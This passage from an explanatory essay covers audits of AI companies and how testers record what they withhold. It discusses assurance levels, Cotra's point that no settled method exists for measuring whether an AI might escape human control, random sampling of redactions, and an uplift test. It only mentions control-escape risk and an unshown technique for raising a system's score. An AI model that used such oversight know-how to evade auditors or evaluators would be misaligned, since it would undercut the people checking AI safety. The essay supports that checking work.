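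Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers read secrets under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues propose adapting some of those terms for audits of AI companies. An especially sensitive file might go to only a few of the auditors, who would read it at the company's offices. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. Auditors would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and a separate body would oversee them. One reason to want that oversight is that many of the people proposing these rules work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could expect to get some of the auditing work.

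Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. The first level is the best that evaluators do now, and it depends heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private information and looks at the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level, so even a very good auditor today may miss something the company hid.

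Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of AI, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that it's too early to talk about auditing when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against well-known rules, but an AI auditor often has only their own judgement, which other researchers can't improve on if they can't see the evidence.

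METR's experience at Anthropic supports her. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. It would help if many more people could read the evidence.

But the objection is stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor can confirm that a model scored 61 percent, that the filters were off, or that a blacked-out answer contains a recipe, and another competent auditor would probably agree. Private audits suit facts like these, which make up most of what a dangerous-capability benchmark produces. Auditors are more likely to disagree about how dangerous the model is, so companies should let two groups of them read the same evidence and publish their opinions separately. If the groups disagree, readers will at least know that the evidence is unclear.

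An auditor can also keep a company honest by checking a random sample of its redactions. Suppose a company has blacked out 100 passages, 10 of them only because they were embarrassing. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which 20 the auditor will pick.

### A checklist for each omission

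Testers should keep a short record of everything they withhold, and they can publish most of that record. If the headteacher's testers withheld their notes on how they raised System D's score from 29 to 71, the record might look like this.

| Entry | What the testers write |
|---|---|
| Reason | Danger. A pupil could use the notes today. The testers are not protecting a trade secret or keeping questions out of training data |
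| Effect on the conclusion | The score of 71 is unchanged, but readers can't check how the testers reached it |
| Outside reviewer | A named teacher at another school, whom System D's maker did not choose, has read the notes and agrees |
| Review date | 1 September, or sooner if somebody else publishes the same technique |

The entry on the conclusion needs two parts because a redaction can leave a conclusion unchanged but hide the reasons for it. This happened in METR's report on Anthropic's research. In such a case, the statement "The redactions did not affect our conclusions" would be true but would give readers too much confidence.

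The reviewer should read the withheld material rather than a description of it, and should be able to disagree publicly. A named person should be responsible for meeting the review date and face a consequence for missing it, even if that is only having their name appear on a public list of overdue reviews. If publishing the record would reveal a secret, the testers can give the full record to the reviewer and publish only its hash until the danger has passed.

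A few signs suggest that testers are withholding too much:

- Developers or other defenders keep asking for the same missing detail.
- The testers give the same reason for every omission, or review dates pass and nothing happens.
- Somebody else has published the material, and it's still restricted.
- The omissions are mostly bad news. If a company has redacted five of the 50 passages that make it look good and 20 of the 50 that make it look bad, an outsider should read those 20 first.

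Others suggest that they are withholding too little:

- A colleague who has seen only the public draft can name the missing model or guess the missing answer.
- People who read the draft do better at a harmless version of the task than people who have only a search engine.
- After publication, developers see users trying requests that closely resemble the report's examples.
- Restricted files turn up with people who never applied for them.

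Testers can check the first two signs before publishing. They could give the draft to 10 pupils and a search engine to another 10, and ask both groups to set off a spare bell in an empty classroom. If six pupils with the draft succeed and two with the search engine do, the draft has an uplift ratio of 3, and the testers should find out which paragraph helped.
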